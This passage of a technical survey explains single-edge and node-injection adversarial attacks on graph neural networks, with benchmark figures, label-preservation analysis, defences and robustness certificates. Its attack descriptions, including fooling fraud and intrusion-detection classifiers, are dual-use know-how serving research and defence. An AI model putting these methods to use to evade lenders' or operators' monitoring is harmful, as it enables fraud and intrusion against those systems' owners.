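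| Features of the neighbour with the fewest links | 61.2 | 34.5 | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| One link of a random node | 70.5 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 82.7 |
| Any one link in the graph | 29.7 | 11.9 | 15.3 | 82.0 |

When the attacker has to use a random node, changing its features does about as much harm as changing one of its links on Cora and Citeseer, but changing a link does more harm on Pubmed. The attacker gains much more by choosing the node. On all three citation graphs, the target's neighbour with the fewest links was a better choice than the node with the largest gradient, as the GCN's scaling by degree would suggest.

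An attacker who may change any link in the graph does by far the most damage on the citation graphs. But the changed link can touch the target, so the last row does not measure an indirect attack. On Cora, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 29.7%, so one link changed about 63% of the correct predictions, close to the 68% implied by MiBTack's direct attacks.

The attacker changes the features of only one node, but the changes can be large. On Cora, the attacker may change 14 words, when an average paper contains about 18 vocabulary words. The limits on Twitter are looser than the paper's own rule that changes should stay below the average for the data. The attacker may alter up to 1,000 word frequencies, although an average user has about 520 that are not zero, and may shift each by about 11 times the average non-zero value. These loose limits may be why changing features did so much more harm than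 changing a link on Twitter, where accounts average 46 links.

Finkelshtein and colleagues also compare their single-edge attack with the influencer version of Nettack, using the 67% and 62% that Zügner and colleagues reported for Cora and Citeseer. The comparison is unfair in both directions because Nettack could make several changes per target but could not add links to the target, and the GCN it attacked started from 90% accuracy on a hand-picked set of targets.

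In another test, they trained eight-layer networks so that a node's features could travel further. The attack weakened with distance between the attacker and the target up to about four steps, after which distance made little difference. They suggest that the extra layers learn to pass on little of their input, which also blocks the attacker's signal.

### Adding one new node

An outsider may find it easier to add a node than to edit an existing link. The lender or social network stores existing links in its own database, so changing one requires access to that database or control of an account at one end of the link. Anyone who can open an account can add a node. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) also distinguishes creating new records from modifying old ones.

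*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a GNN that detects attacks in a graph of traffic between computers. An intruder who controls a few computers can add edges to this graph by making new connections from them, and can add nodes by bringing in outside devices. But the intruder cannot edit the graph directly, including the features of its nodes and edges.

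Using new accounts also has obstacles. A lender may check identities, and a friendship on a social network usually needs the consent of both people. The fraudster can accept a request from their own second account, but consent is harder to get when the target is someone else, unless the network lets people follow each other without permission.

Attaching a new node to the target adds an edge to the target, so in graph terms it is a direct attack with one edge. Unlike in the attacks in earlier sections, the attacker invents the features at the other end of the edge. In the toy graph, suppose t has n neighbours like a, each with a score of +1, and the attacker attaches a new node with a score of x to t. The new node has the same weight as each of the others, so the label changes if x is below −n. No real node in the toy graph scores below −1, so connecting t to one would not change the label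 even if t had only one neighbour. An invented node with a score of −1.1 would change it in that case, and one with a score of −5 would change it if t had four neighbours.

The breakdown-point argument is strongest in this situation, because the attacker can come much closer to an arbitrarily bad input. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) proves a related result for GNNs without ReLU. For any edge flip, a new node with suitable features can give the target the same prediction as the flip would. To imitate an added link, the new node connects to both ends of that link, which takes two edges instead of one.

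*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) was an early study of attacks that add nodes to a graph, and used them to poison the training data. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* reduces the attack to one new node with one edge, added after training. The edge may go to the target or to one of its neighbours. OPTI optimises the features and the edge together, starting afresh for each target. G-NIA trains a neural network to produce both and, once trained, is about 500 times as fast.

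The researchers tested the attacks on Citeseer and on samples of Reddit and an Amazon product graph. After G-NIA's attack, a GCN misclassified 99.9% of nodes on Reddit, 98.8% on the Amazon graph and about 86% on Citeseer. These figures include nodes that the GCN already got wrong. On Citeseer, where it had already misclassified 22%, the attack changed about 81% of the correct predictions.

The attack's success depends mostly on the invented features. When the researchers instead copied the features of a random real node from the class the model was most likely to confuse with the correct one, the misclassification rate never rose above 33% on any graph or network. Citeseer was harder to attack than the other two graphs because its features only record whether each word is present, so the attacker cannot choose extreme values. OPTI's misclassification rate there was 87% when the new paper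 could have only as many words as the average paper, and 95% when it could have as many as the longest.

The near-perfect results on Reddit also depend on how the researchers prepared the graph. They drew 12,000 of its 232,965 posts at random and kept the largest connected part. Random sampling keeps roughly one in 19 of each post's links, which makes it easier for one new neighbour to change any target's prediction.

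Adding one node with one edge has since become a common attack setting. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) lists three attacks that use it by default, including the one in *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023), which tries to produce a particular wrong label without access to the model's gradients. Lan and Yuan's TIRBA also needs only the model's output probabilities. It always links the new node to the target, so with a budget of one edge it chooses only that node's features. It reached a misclassification rate of almost 94% on Pubmed. On the same graph, Finkelshtein and colleagues lowered a GCN's accuracy to 10.1% with one new node, compared with 15.3% for the best link between existing nodes.

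### Adding thousands of nodes with one link each

*Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to networks of factory equipment and power grids. For example, an attacker might register a fake sensor to make a monitoring system classify a compromised machine as safe. Because rules about which devices may communicate make new connections hard to obtain, the paper's attack, SEGIA, gives each injected node exactly one link, to a target or to a node near it.

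"Single-edge" therefore describes each new node rather than the whole attack. SEGIA added 2,099 nodes to the Amazon graph, 2,001 to Reddit and 33,869 to OGB-arXiv, in each case one new node for every five real ones. This added thousands of edges at once, although CANA, an earlier injection attack, would have used three to 14 times as many for the same number of nodes.

SEGIA builds each new node's features from the target's surroundings and rewards similarity between the node and its one neighbour. This helps the attack against defences that remove links between dissimilar nodes. Its surrogate model also removes such links, so the attack favours new nodes whose links would be kept.

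Liang and colleagues tested SEGIA on two networks, one defended by FLAG, which trains on slightly altered features, and the other by GNNGuard, which weakens links between dissimilar nodes. SEGIA caused them to misclassify between 73% and 84% of the targets, compared with 13% to 36% without an attack. The best rival attack was 23 to 43 percentage points behind. SEGIA's lead was less consistent on undefended networks. When the new nodes made up 5% of the graph, it was clearly ahead on Pubmed, roughly level on Cora and behind on another version of Cora.

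SEGIA was motivated by industrial networks, but its test graphs contain posts, products and papers. The Reddit and Amazon graphs appear to be the same thinned samples that G-NIA attacked. Liang and colleagues also tried two denser Amazon graphs, where products average 31 and 36 links. The misclassification rate after the attack was only 6% and 8% with GNNGuard, and 18% and 30% with FLAG. They attribute these results to dilution, and argue that industrial networks are usually sparse by design. Whether SEGIA would work on a real factory network therefore depends largely on how many connections each machine has.

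## Whether the changed edge also changes the correct answer

A successful attack exposes a mistake only if the target's correct label stays the same. A person can usually confirm this for an altered image. In a graph, the links are part of the evidence for the label, so changing one may change which label the evidence supports.

The problem is worst for nodes with few neighbours. In the four-node graph, t's own features favour neither class, and linking it to u leaves it with one neighbour from each class. The attack counts as a success, but someone who saw only the altered graph would have little reason to prefer either label.

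### Limits meant to keep the label the same

Dai and colleagues define an attack as a change to the graph that leaves the correct answer the same. They could enforce this rule exactly on an artificial task, deciding whether a graph has one, two or three separate pieces, because a simple program can count the pieces. A GNN answered more than 92% of these questions correctly before the attack. Their genetic algorithm cut this to between 39% and 66% in 11 of 12 settings without changing the number of pieces, so the new errors were real mistakes. However, the task concerns whole graphs, not single nodes.

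No program can check a paper's subject in this way, so for node classification they relied on their limit of one nearby deletion, since two might change the correct label. They thought it "highly possible" that their altered graphs were valid, because the change was tiny and the features stayed the same. Their examples were mixed. In one, the target lost a neighbour of its own class but kept several others, and they called the GCN over-sensitive for changing its answer. In another, the deleted edge led to a large community of nodes from one class, and they judged the GCN's new prediction reasonable. The limit also does little to ensure that the correct label stays the same for a paper with only one link, since the attacker may delete that link.

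Zügner and colleagues argued that a budget might not be enough and gave Nettack two further tests. One compares the degrees of all the nodes before and after the attack. It assumes that the number of nodes with degree d follows a power law, d^−α, and estimates α for the original graph, the altered graph and the two combined. The change passes if separate values of α fit the degrees hardly better than a shared one. The threshold is so strict that two independent samples from the same power law would fail 95% of the time, but the altered graph is not an independent sample, because one flip changes the degrees of only two nodes.

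The other test covers changes to features. The attacker may add a word to a paper only if that word has appeared often enough alongside the paper's existing words. Without this test, Nettack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

These tests make an attack harder to notice, and the degree test stopped the degree distribution from drifting as the number of changes grew. Neither checks the target's label. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) show in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* that repeated edge swaps can turn a homophilous graph into a heterophilous one without changing the degree distribution, so the degree test would miss the change. For example, suppose one link joins two theory papers and another joins two neural-networks papers. Replacing them with two links that each join a theory paper to a different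 neural-networks paper leaves all four papers with the same number of links.

Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested four such measures on Cora in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*. Two compare degrees, one compares how often a node's neighbours link to each other, and one compares how similar nodes are to their neighbours. The researchers used PGD to propose four times as many edges as the budget allowed, then kept the ones that raised each measure least. This lowered the measures by 64% to 100%, while the attack lost at most two percentage points of its effect on accuracy. With edges chosen this way, the measures stayed close to zero until the attacker had changed about 5% to 12% of the edges. One edge is about 0.02% of Cora's edges, so measures of this kind are almost useless for judging a single-edge attack.

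Jo and colleagues propose a replacement that trains a GNN to recognise attack edges. It detected them better than eleven other methods in 23 of 28 comparisons. However, it still measures how suspicious an edge looks, not whether the edge changes the correct answer. An odd-looking citation can leave a paper's subject unchanged, and an ordinary-looking one can be misleading.

### Synthetic graphs with a known best answer

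Gosch and colleagues dealt with the missing human judge by generating graphs from rules they had chosen themselves. Each graph has 1,000 nodes, which the generator creates one at a time:

1. Choose one of two classes for the node at random.
2. Draw its features from a bell curve centred on the average for its class.
3. Link it to each earlier node with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not.

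A node has 3.9 neighbours on average, of which 3.2 share its class, almost the same as in Cora.

Anyone who knows these rules can calculate the most probable class of a new node from its features, its links and the labels of the other nodes. This calculation is the Bayes classifier, and no other classifier can be right more often. If the two classes are the same size, the logarithm of the odds in favour of a class is

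F + w × (s − d)

where F is the evidence from the node's own features, s is the number of neighbours in that class, and d is the number in the other class. The weight w follows from the two linking probabilities and is about 1.44, so each link multiplies the odds by about 4.2.

Suppose a node has uninformative features and one neighbour. The odds are 4.2 to 1 that it belongs to its neighbour's class, a probability of 81%. One added link to the other class makes the two classes equally probable, and a second makes the other class more probable. A node with three neighbours in its own class and one in the other needs three added links to the other class before its most probable class changes.

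Deleting a link to the node's own class has the same effect on these odds as adding a link to the other class. Allowing only deletions, as Dai and colleagues did, therefore makes each flip no less likely to change the correct label, although it makes the attack on the GCN much weaker. The formula contains only the target's own links, so in this model an indirect attack cannot change the correct label. Any prediction that it changes from right to wrong is therefore a real mistake.

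How much links matter depends on how informative the node features are. Gosch and colleagues control this with K, the distance between the two class averages in standard deviations. A classifier that sees only features is right 51% of the time at K = 0.1, little better than guessing, and 99% of the time at K = 5. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose correct label changed when the attacker linked them to nodes of the other class.

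| Added links | K = 0.1 | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 73.0 | 58.1 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Target's degree | 75.7 | 60.0 | 49.1 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Target's degree plus two | 100 | 100 | 92.9 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

For K up to 3, the correct label changes on average after at most as many flips as the node has neighbours.

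The column for K = 1.5 is probably the closest to Cora. In that column, a network that ignored the links was 74% accurate and a GCN was 87% accurate, compared with the 75% and 87% that Zhu and colleagues measured for the same kinds of network on Cora. If Cora behaves like this model, one edge changes the correct label of about 7% of papers. An attacker with full knowledge can fool a GCN on about two-thirds of all papers with one edge, so roughly nine in ten of those successes would be real mistakes by the GCN.

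Larger budgets change the correct label much more often. When Gosch and colleagues used Nettack to choose the edges, with its usual budget of the target's degree plus two, the correct label changed for 90% of nodes at K = 1.5. Nettack's near-total success on Cora with that budget is therefore weak evidence that the GCN was wrong about the altered graphs.

### Keeping an answer for too long

A model can also fail by not changing its answer when it should. Gosch and colleagues start from a graph on which the model agrees with a reference classifier, in this case the Bayes classifier. An altered graph is adversarial if the model changes its answer and the reference does not. If the reference changes its answer and the model does not, they call the model over-robust. For example, no edge change could alter the answer of a model that labelled every paper "theory", but the model would be over-robust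 on every theory paper whose correct label had changed.

Over-robustness here is the share of a model's resistance to edge flips that lies beyond the point where the correct label changes. If a prediction stays the same through ten flips but the correct label stays the same through only six, the share is 40%. The table gives this percentage for a GCN when the attack budget equals the target's degree. The weakest attack links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. GR-BCD is a greedy attack related to PR-BCD that uses the gradients of the model under attack.

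| Attack | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar nodes | 30.3 | 19.8 |
| Nettack | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| GR-BCD | 7.6 | 1.4 |

The share is smaller for stronger attacks because they usually change the GCN's answer before the correct label changes. All the GNNs were over-robust to the weakest attack. At K = 0.5, the GCN's share was 30.3%, close to the 35.6% for a network that ignored links, which is the maximum possible under this attack.

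Over-robustness can do practical harm. If an attacker takes over a legitimate social media account and uses it to contact malicious accounts, an over-robust model will keep labelling the account as legitimate.

Label propagation, which spreads known labels along edges, reduced over-robustness. At K = 0.5, applying it to the GCN's predictions lowered the over-robust share under the weakest attack from 30.3% to 20.9% and raised accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1%. This is probably because a GCN uses only the features of a node's neighbours, while the Bayes classifier and label propagation also use their labels.

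Ignoring changes in the correct label can also distort comparisons between models. Under an attack that added random links to the other class, label propagation ranked as the least robust method by the usual measure. When Gosch and colleagues discounted flips beyond the change in the correct label, it ranked as the most robust for K up to 0.5. Under strong attacks such as GR-BCD, the two measures gave similar rankings.

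They also prove that, for a node newly added to a graph, robustness need not reduce accuracy. A model that always agrees with the Bayes classifier is as accurate as possible and is neither fooled nor over-robust. However, a model with no adversarial or over-robust examples can still be inaccurate. A model that always disagreed with the Bayes classifier would have none, because the definitions count only cases where the two agreed before the graph changed.

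### More than ten edges on Cora-ML

No Bayes classifier is available for a real citation graph, so on Cora-ML Gosch and colleagues could only count how many added edges a GCN withstood. They connected each target paper to the papers in a wrong class that were most similar to it according to the GCN, and stopped when the prediction changed or they had added 128 edges. Among papers with one edge, the median withstood more than ten added edges. They suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, because in the synthetic graphs the correct label of such a node changes after far fewer added edges.

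The edges in this experiment were chosen very differently from those in the experiment where one edge could fool a GCN on most Cora papers, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. In the four-node graph, one link to u was enough to change t's label because u and its neighbour w both have scores of −1. If the attacker instead links t to nodes of the other class that have scores of only −0.1 and no other links, it takes 11 of them to change the label, because each has the same weight on t as a, whose score is +1. The Bayes classifier in the synthetic graphs would count each of those links in full because it uses the neighbour's label, not its features.

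Gosch and colleagues attribute the GCN's known vulnerability to the least resistant quarter of its predictions. That can only be part of the explanation, since a well-chosen edge changes the predictions for far more than a quarter of papers. The choices of edge and wrong class probably matter more. An attacker picks the wrong class that is easiest to reach, while the paper-by-paper results in Gosch and colleagues' appendix use the one that needed the most edges.

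The GCN may have been right to keep its answer after ten added edges. Some papers contain words that clearly identify their subject, and the added neighbours were the members of the wrong class that looked most like the target. Label propagation provides better evidence about whether the GCN needed to be so resistant. With most of Cora-ML's labels available, it changed its answer after fewer than half as many edges as the GCN, yet its accuracy was 84% against the GCN's 87%. Combining the two methods also reduced resistance and kept accuracy at 87%. Much of the GCN's resistance was therefore unnecessary for accuracy.

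### How far the argument carries over to real graphs

The synthetic graphs are much simpler than real ones. They have two classes where Cora has seven, and each link is drawn independently. The Bayes classifier is given the label of every node except the target, while the model in the usual Cora experiments is given only 140 labels. The synthetic graphs also lack the few very well-connected nodes found in many real networks, but Gosch and colleagues repeated the tests on graphs that have such nodes and got similar results. On those graphs, Nettack's degree test made almost no difference to over-robustness at budgets from one edge to the target's degree plus two.

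Jo and colleagues point out that the analysis is hard to extend to real graphs, where no one knows the best classifier. In *AHSG*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) try to build label preservation into the attack itself. Their method replaces the vector that a surrogate GNN computes for each node with a mixture of vectors from nodes of the same class, on the reasoning that a mixture keeps whatever the members of a class have in common. It picks the mixture that does the most harm in the later layers, then uses PGD to find edge flips that reproduce it. They also generated synthetic graphs and used a Bayes classifier to check that the attack preserved the labels. On real graphs, however, the method relies on a GNN to represent what a node means, even though the attack is meant to test whether GNNs classify nodes correctly.

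A more basic objection is that a citation does not decide what a paper is about. A theory paper is still a theory paper after someone adds a false link to it, and a fraudster who connects to a reliable customer is still a fraudster. On this view, no edge flip changes the correct label, so every prediction that an attack changes from right to wrong is a mistake.

The reply is that a classifier cannot tell a false link from a genuine one. If most papers with certain words and links are about neural networks, the best answer for such a paper is "neural networks", even though that answer will be wrong for a theory paper with forged links. A model that ignored links to get the forged case right would get more of the genuine cases wrong.

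The lender loses money either way, but the remedy differs. If the evidence still favours "bad risk" after the fraudster adds a connection, a better model could catch the fraud. If the evidence now favours "good risk", no model working from the same data can be expected to catch it, so the lender has to check whether the connection is genuine.

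## Defences and proofs against small edge changes

A single-edge attack succeeds when a false neighbour enters the average, carries enough weight to matter, and reaches a network that has never trained on such a neighbour. Defences try to prevent one of these conditions by filtering out suspicious links, replacing the average with a calculation that one neighbour cannot change much, or training the network on altered graphs. A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one, so some researchers work on certificates, which prove that no allowed set of edge flips can change a prediction.

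### Filtering out links between unlike nodes

Most harmful edges in a citation graph join papers on different subjects, so a defender can look for links between nodes with dissimilar features. Wu and colleagues, who proposed the integrated-gradient attack, also proposed one of the simplest filters, which deletes a link if the Jaccard similarity of the two papers is too low. This similarity is the number of words the papers share divided by the number that appear in either. GNNGuard makes a similar comparison inside the network and gives links between dissimilar nodes less weight, or none.

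This kind of filter needs the target's own features to be informative. In the four-node graph, t's features favour neither class, so t is equally similar to its real neighbour a and the false neighbour u. The filter can keep both links, which leaves the attack in place, or delete both, which leaves t on the decision boundary. Clearer features would help the filter compare neighbours, but they would also make the target harder to attack even without the filter.

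Filters also assume that genuine neighbours are alike, which is untrue of heterophilous graphs. In *GJDNet*, Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that attacks link nodes with dissimilar features in homophilous graphs but similar ones in heterophilous graphs. If so, a similarity filter on a heterophilous graph would delete genuine links and keep the false ones. This is consistent with the earlier result that attackers usually join nodes of different classes even in heterophilous graphs, because two nodes can have similar features but different labels.

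Cui and colleagues' defence, GJDNet, splits each node's features into several parts and compares neighbours on each part separately, so a false neighbour should disturb only some parts. It makes no assumption about whether neighbours are alike. It also draws a sphere around each class and treats a node outside every sphere as ambiguous. A lender could send such cases to a human reviewer.

### Replacing the average

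Chen and colleagues keep every link but replace the weighted mean with a median, taken separately for each entry in the nodes' lists of numbers. Suppose t has four neighbours like a, each with a score of +1, and ignore ReLU and the trained weights. A two-layer network that takes medians gives t a score of 0.5. Linking t to u doesn't change that score, even if u and w have scores of −100. With the weighted mean, scores of about −3.6 were enough to change the label.

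The median protects a target less well when it has only one neighbour. The same link lowers t's score from 0.5 to 0, a tie between the classes. A more extreme u would not lower it further, because t's own value is then the middle of the three.

Chen and colleagues also tested a trimmed mean, which discards the highest 45% and the lowest 45% of the values, rounding each count down, and averages the rest. This equals the median for ten or fewer inputs, so the two unsurprisingly performed almost equally well. Neither lowered accuracy much on unaltered graphs. On Cora, the GCN scored 86.6%, the median 87.0% and the trimmed mean 87.2%. On Pubmed, they scored 85.7%, 86.0% and 85.2%, respectively.

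They then attacked 1,000 random test nodes per graph with Nettack, using budgets from one to five edges. Their robustness measure multiplies the accuracy at each budget by the budget and adds the results, so a perfect network scores 15. The table gives the scores for direct attacks.

| Graph | GCN | Jaccard filter | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2.05 | 3.89 | 4.50 | 4.59 |
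| Cora-ML | 2.95 | 4.32 | 5.51 | 5.68 |
| Citeseer | 1.98 | 3.16 | 3.56 | 3.67 |
| Pubmed | 1.14 | 2.13 | 3.80 | 3.71 |

The median more than doubled the GCN's score on Cora, to 4.59 out of 15, but that is a weighted average accuracy of only 31%. The score also depends little on single-edge robustness, because accuracy at a budget of one contributes at most one of the 15 points. Chen and colleagues report separately that, with a budget of one edge, the median and the trimmed mean beat every other network they tested on all four graphs. They attribute this to the median's breakdown point of one half, since every node in their graphs has at least two inputs, counting itself.

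RUNG, a later design, also changes the aggregation step. It limits the influence of neighbours whose features are far from the node's own, so it combines filtering with robust averaging.

### Training on altered graphs

Dai and colleagues tried the form of this defence that takes the least computation, deleting random edges during training. It improved accuracy under their deletion attack by only about one percentage point. A random deletion is seldom the most harmful one, so training rarely includes the kind of change an attacker would choose. It also includes no added edges, which cause most of the damage.

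A stronger version trains the network on edge changes chosen by an attack. Xu and colleagues did this by alternating PGD steps on the graph with training steps on the weights. This takes more computation and prepares the network mainly for attacks similar to the one used in training.

### How defended networks did in the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues also ran their seven attacks against defended networks, with the same choice of targets. GNNGuard was the most effective defence on the citation graphs. One-edge attacks changed an average of 5.0% of its correct predictions in evasion and 5.9% in poisoning, while the best attack on an undefended GCN changed about a third. The table gives GNNGuard's misclassification rates in percent.

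| Graph | Evasion, average of attacks | Evasion, best attack | Poisoning, average of attacks | Poisoning, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 7.4 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Citeseer | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Pubmed | 3.8 | 6.5 | 5.1 | 6.5 |

A 5% rate means that two or three of the 50 targets in each run changed label. Ten of the 50 are the nodes with the smallest margins, so GNNGuard protected most of the targets that were easiest to attack.

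L¹D-RND, the rule that uses no model, was the best attack on Pubmed in both evasion and poisoning. Across three defended networks, three citation graphs and five budgets, it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. FGA did well against undefended networks but badly against all the defended ones. Both results fit Ngo and colleagues' suggestion that many defences are built to counter the edges that optimised attacks select.

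GNNGuard was much better than the typical defence. On these graphs, defended networks had an average misclassification rate of 20% with one edge changed and 41% with five, compared with 28% and 52% for undefended networks. The defences reduced Nettack's average success rate from 49% to 32% in evasion and from 54% to 24% in poisoning, so they helped more when the network retrained on the altered graph. With one edge changed, GNNGuard did slightly worse in poisoning than in evasion.

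On Chameleon, no attack changed any of GNNGuard's predictions, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge in the graph. A network without edges classifies each node from its own features, so flipping edges cannot change its predictions. The benchmark's misclassification rate does not include the accuracy lost by deleting edges, because it counts only nodes that the network classified correctly before the attack. A network that used none of Cora's edges would also have a misclassification rate of zero, although its accuracy on the original graph would be about 75% instead of 87%. A low misclassification rate is therefore informative only alongside the network's accuracy without an attack.

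RUNG did best on the heterophilous graphs. In evasion, every single-edge attack changed less than 3% of RUNG's correct predictions. After retraining on the altered graph, the rates rose to 6–21% on Squirrel and 7–16% on Chameleon. The weakest attack on Squirrel reached 6%, so random differences between training runs can explain at most about 6 points of FGA's 21%. The rest probably comes from the false edge's effect on training.

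### Protection for nodes with few links

Defences protect low-degree nodes least, and these are the nodes whose predicted class a single edge can most easily change. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences on Cora and Citeseer after using Metattack to add 25% false links. One was the Jaccard filter, and the other replaces the adjacency matrix with a simplified, low-rank version. Both defended networks were less accurate on nodes with few links than on well-connected ones. A GCN shows the same pattern on unaltered graphs, so the attack did not cause the whole gap. Adding 25% false links is also a far larger change than adding one edge.

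Filtering alone cannot close this gap. If a filter deletes a false link from a paper with one real citation, the paper still has only one neighbour, and if it deletes the real link by mistake, the paper has no real neighbour. Fang, Liu and colleagues therefore also add links from low-degree nodes to similar nodes. They also build a second graph that joins each node to those with the most similar features. An attacker who changes only edges cannot alter this second graph. In the toy graph, giving a one-neighbour target eight more genuine neighbours would raise the number of edges an attacker needs from one to eight. Ngo and colleagues suggest that future defences prioritise low-degree nodes.

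### Attacks designed for the defence

All the attacks in Chen and colleagues' comparison came from Nettack, which chooses its changes using a linear surrogate model and does not account for medians or filters. An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. If a Jaccard filter deletes links between papers with no words in common, the attacker can link the target only to papers that share a word with it. An average Cora paper contains about 18 of the 1,433 vocabulary words. Even if papers drew their words evenly from the vocabulary, about one paper in five would share a word with the target, leaving about 550 candidates that would pass the filter.

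SEGIA, which adds nodes with one link each, is adaptive in this sense and got past GNNGuard on several graphs. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports tests of seven popular defences against attacks designed for each one. Most of the defences did no better, or only slightly better, than an undefended network.

Ngo and colleagues cite that warning but leave fully adaptive attacks out of their benchmark, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's model or strategy. They did run a version of PR-BCD that optimises directly against the defended network, and its results were only marginally different from the ordinary version's. This is weak evidence of safety, because a defence that deletes links can leave a gradient attack with no gradient to follow. Slightly changing a deleted link does not affect the output, so its gradient is zero. GNNGuard's 5% is therefore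 the rate for attackers who do not know that the lender uses it. An attacker who suspects it, perhaps because the defence is well known, could do better.

### Bounding the worst case for PageRank models

A certificate for a node is a proof that its margin stays above zero on every graph the attacker is allowed to create. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) gave the first such proof for changes to a graph's edges. The proof covers models that first compute each node's class scores from its own features and then mix the scores across nodes, using weights from personalised PageRank.

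These weights come from a random walk that starts at the target. At each step, the walker follows a random link with probability α and otherwise jumps back to the start. The weight of node j is the share of time that the walker spends there. If Hⱼ is the score that node j's own features give the correct class minus the score they give a rival class, the target's margin against that rival is

m(t) = Σⱼ πₜ(j) × Hⱼ

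where πₜ(j) is the weight of j on t. The trained scores H do not depend on the edges, so an attacker can change the margin only by redirecting the walk.

Let xᵢ be the average total of H that a walker starting at node i collects before its next jump back. The attacker wants the walker to collect as little as possible. Adding a link from i to j helps if xⱼ is lower than the average x of i's neighbours, and deleting a link from i to j helps if xⱼ is higher than that average. The algorithm makes the best allowed changes at every node, recalculates x, and repeats until no change helps. Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this finds the exact worst case when the only limit is on the number of changes per node. The same changes are the worst for every target, so one run for each pair of classes covers the whole graph.

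Limiting the total number of changes makes the problem NP-hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann solve a relaxed version, which gives a lower bound on the worst margin. A positive bound proves that the node is safe, but a negative one does not show whether it is safe.

A limit of one change per node covers every single-edge attack, because a flip changes one link at each of its two ends. It also covers far stronger attacks that change one link at every node at once, so some nodes that no single edge could affect will fail certification. In their experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann used budgets that grow with a node's number of links, and reported how the certified share of nodes fell as the budgets rose. They did not report the share certified against a single edge change. At one of their settings, a node with four links may have three changed and a node with one link may have none, so that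 setting does not test whether one added edge could change the label of a poorly connected paper.

They also found that lowering α from its usual value of 0.85 made many more nodes certifiable and reduced accuracy by at most half a percentage point. In the four-node graph, if t has a score of +0.2 from its own features, linking it to u with α = 0.85 lowers its score from 0.568 to −0.136 and changes its label. With α = 0.5, the score falls from 0.467 to 0.058 and the label stays the same, because the walker spends more of its time at t and less among the neighbours.

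Training the network to keep its worst-case margin large raised the share of certified nodes by around 13% at the budget used in training, against an attacker who could only remove edges. On Citeseer, it also raised the F₁ score, a measure of prediction quality, from 0.70 to between 0.72 and 0.73.

### Solving the worst case exactly

*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) formulates verification as an optimisation problem. Each edge that the attacker may change is a 0-or-1 variable, as is the on or off state of each ReLU. Linear constraints describe the rest of the network, and the program searches for the setting with the lowest margin. This works for networks that sum neighbours' messages with fixed weights, such as the version of GraphSAGE tested in the paper.

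The program repeatedly splits the problem by fixing one variable at a time. For each part, it calculates bounds on the values the network could produce, and it drops the part if the bounds show that the margin cannot fall below zero. Tighter bounds therefore reduce the amount of computation. In a small example with a budget of three changes, the range for one node's value was −9 to 9 when the calculation ignored the budget, −4 to 9 when it included the budget, and −1 to 4 when it also used the four edges already fixed at that stage. The program can stop as soon as it finds a negative margin or proves that none exists.

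Hojny and colleagues tested a two-layer network on every node of Cora and Citeseer. The attacker could delete up to ten edges in total and up to five at any one node. The program proved that 2,223 of Cora's 2,708 nodes (82%) and 2,917 of Citeseer's 3,312 (88%) would keep their labels. A proof for ten deletions also covers one, so at least these shares of nodes would keep their labels after any single deletion. The fastest version took about a tenth of a second per node on average.

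The program checked each paper against only one rival class, chosen by its position in the list of classes, so a paper that passed might still move to another class. It also excluded added edges, because allowing them would make the problem too large for graphs of this size. With only deletions, the program needs to consider just the nodes within two steps of the target. Those nodes would not be enough for a GCN, where deleting a link three steps away can change the degree, and so the weight, of a node two steps away.

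### Voting over random graphs

*Certified Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Structural Perturbation* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses randomised smoothing, which works with any GNN. The method runs the network on thousands of random versions of the graph and returns the label it gives most often. In each version, each pair of nodes that the attacker might change keeps its state (edge or no edge) with probability β, usually set to 0.7 in the paper, and flips otherwise.

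The certificate comes from comparing the random versions of the original graph with those of the attacked graph. Flipping one pair makes any particular random version at most β/(1 − β) times as likely as before, which is 7/3 when β is 0.7. The total vote for all other labels can therefore grow by at most a factor of 7/3. If that total starts below 3/14, or about 21%, it cannot reach one half, so a label that wins more than 79% of the votes is safe from any single edge flip.

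Wang and colleagues extend this reasoning to larger budgets. They also prove that nobody can certify a larger budget than theirs with this kind of noise without using more information about the network. Computing the exact votes would require running the network on every possible random graph, so they estimate the votes using 10,000 to 50,000 samples, with 99.9% confidence.

The smoothing method was tested on a GCN trained on Cora, against an attacker who could change any of the target node's own edges. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes that the smoothed network labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly under attack. On 100 test nodes, it was 0.55 for 5 changed edges, 0.50 for 10 and 0.49 for 15. Certified accuracy cannot fall when the attacker can change fewer edges, so it was at least 0.55 for one edge.

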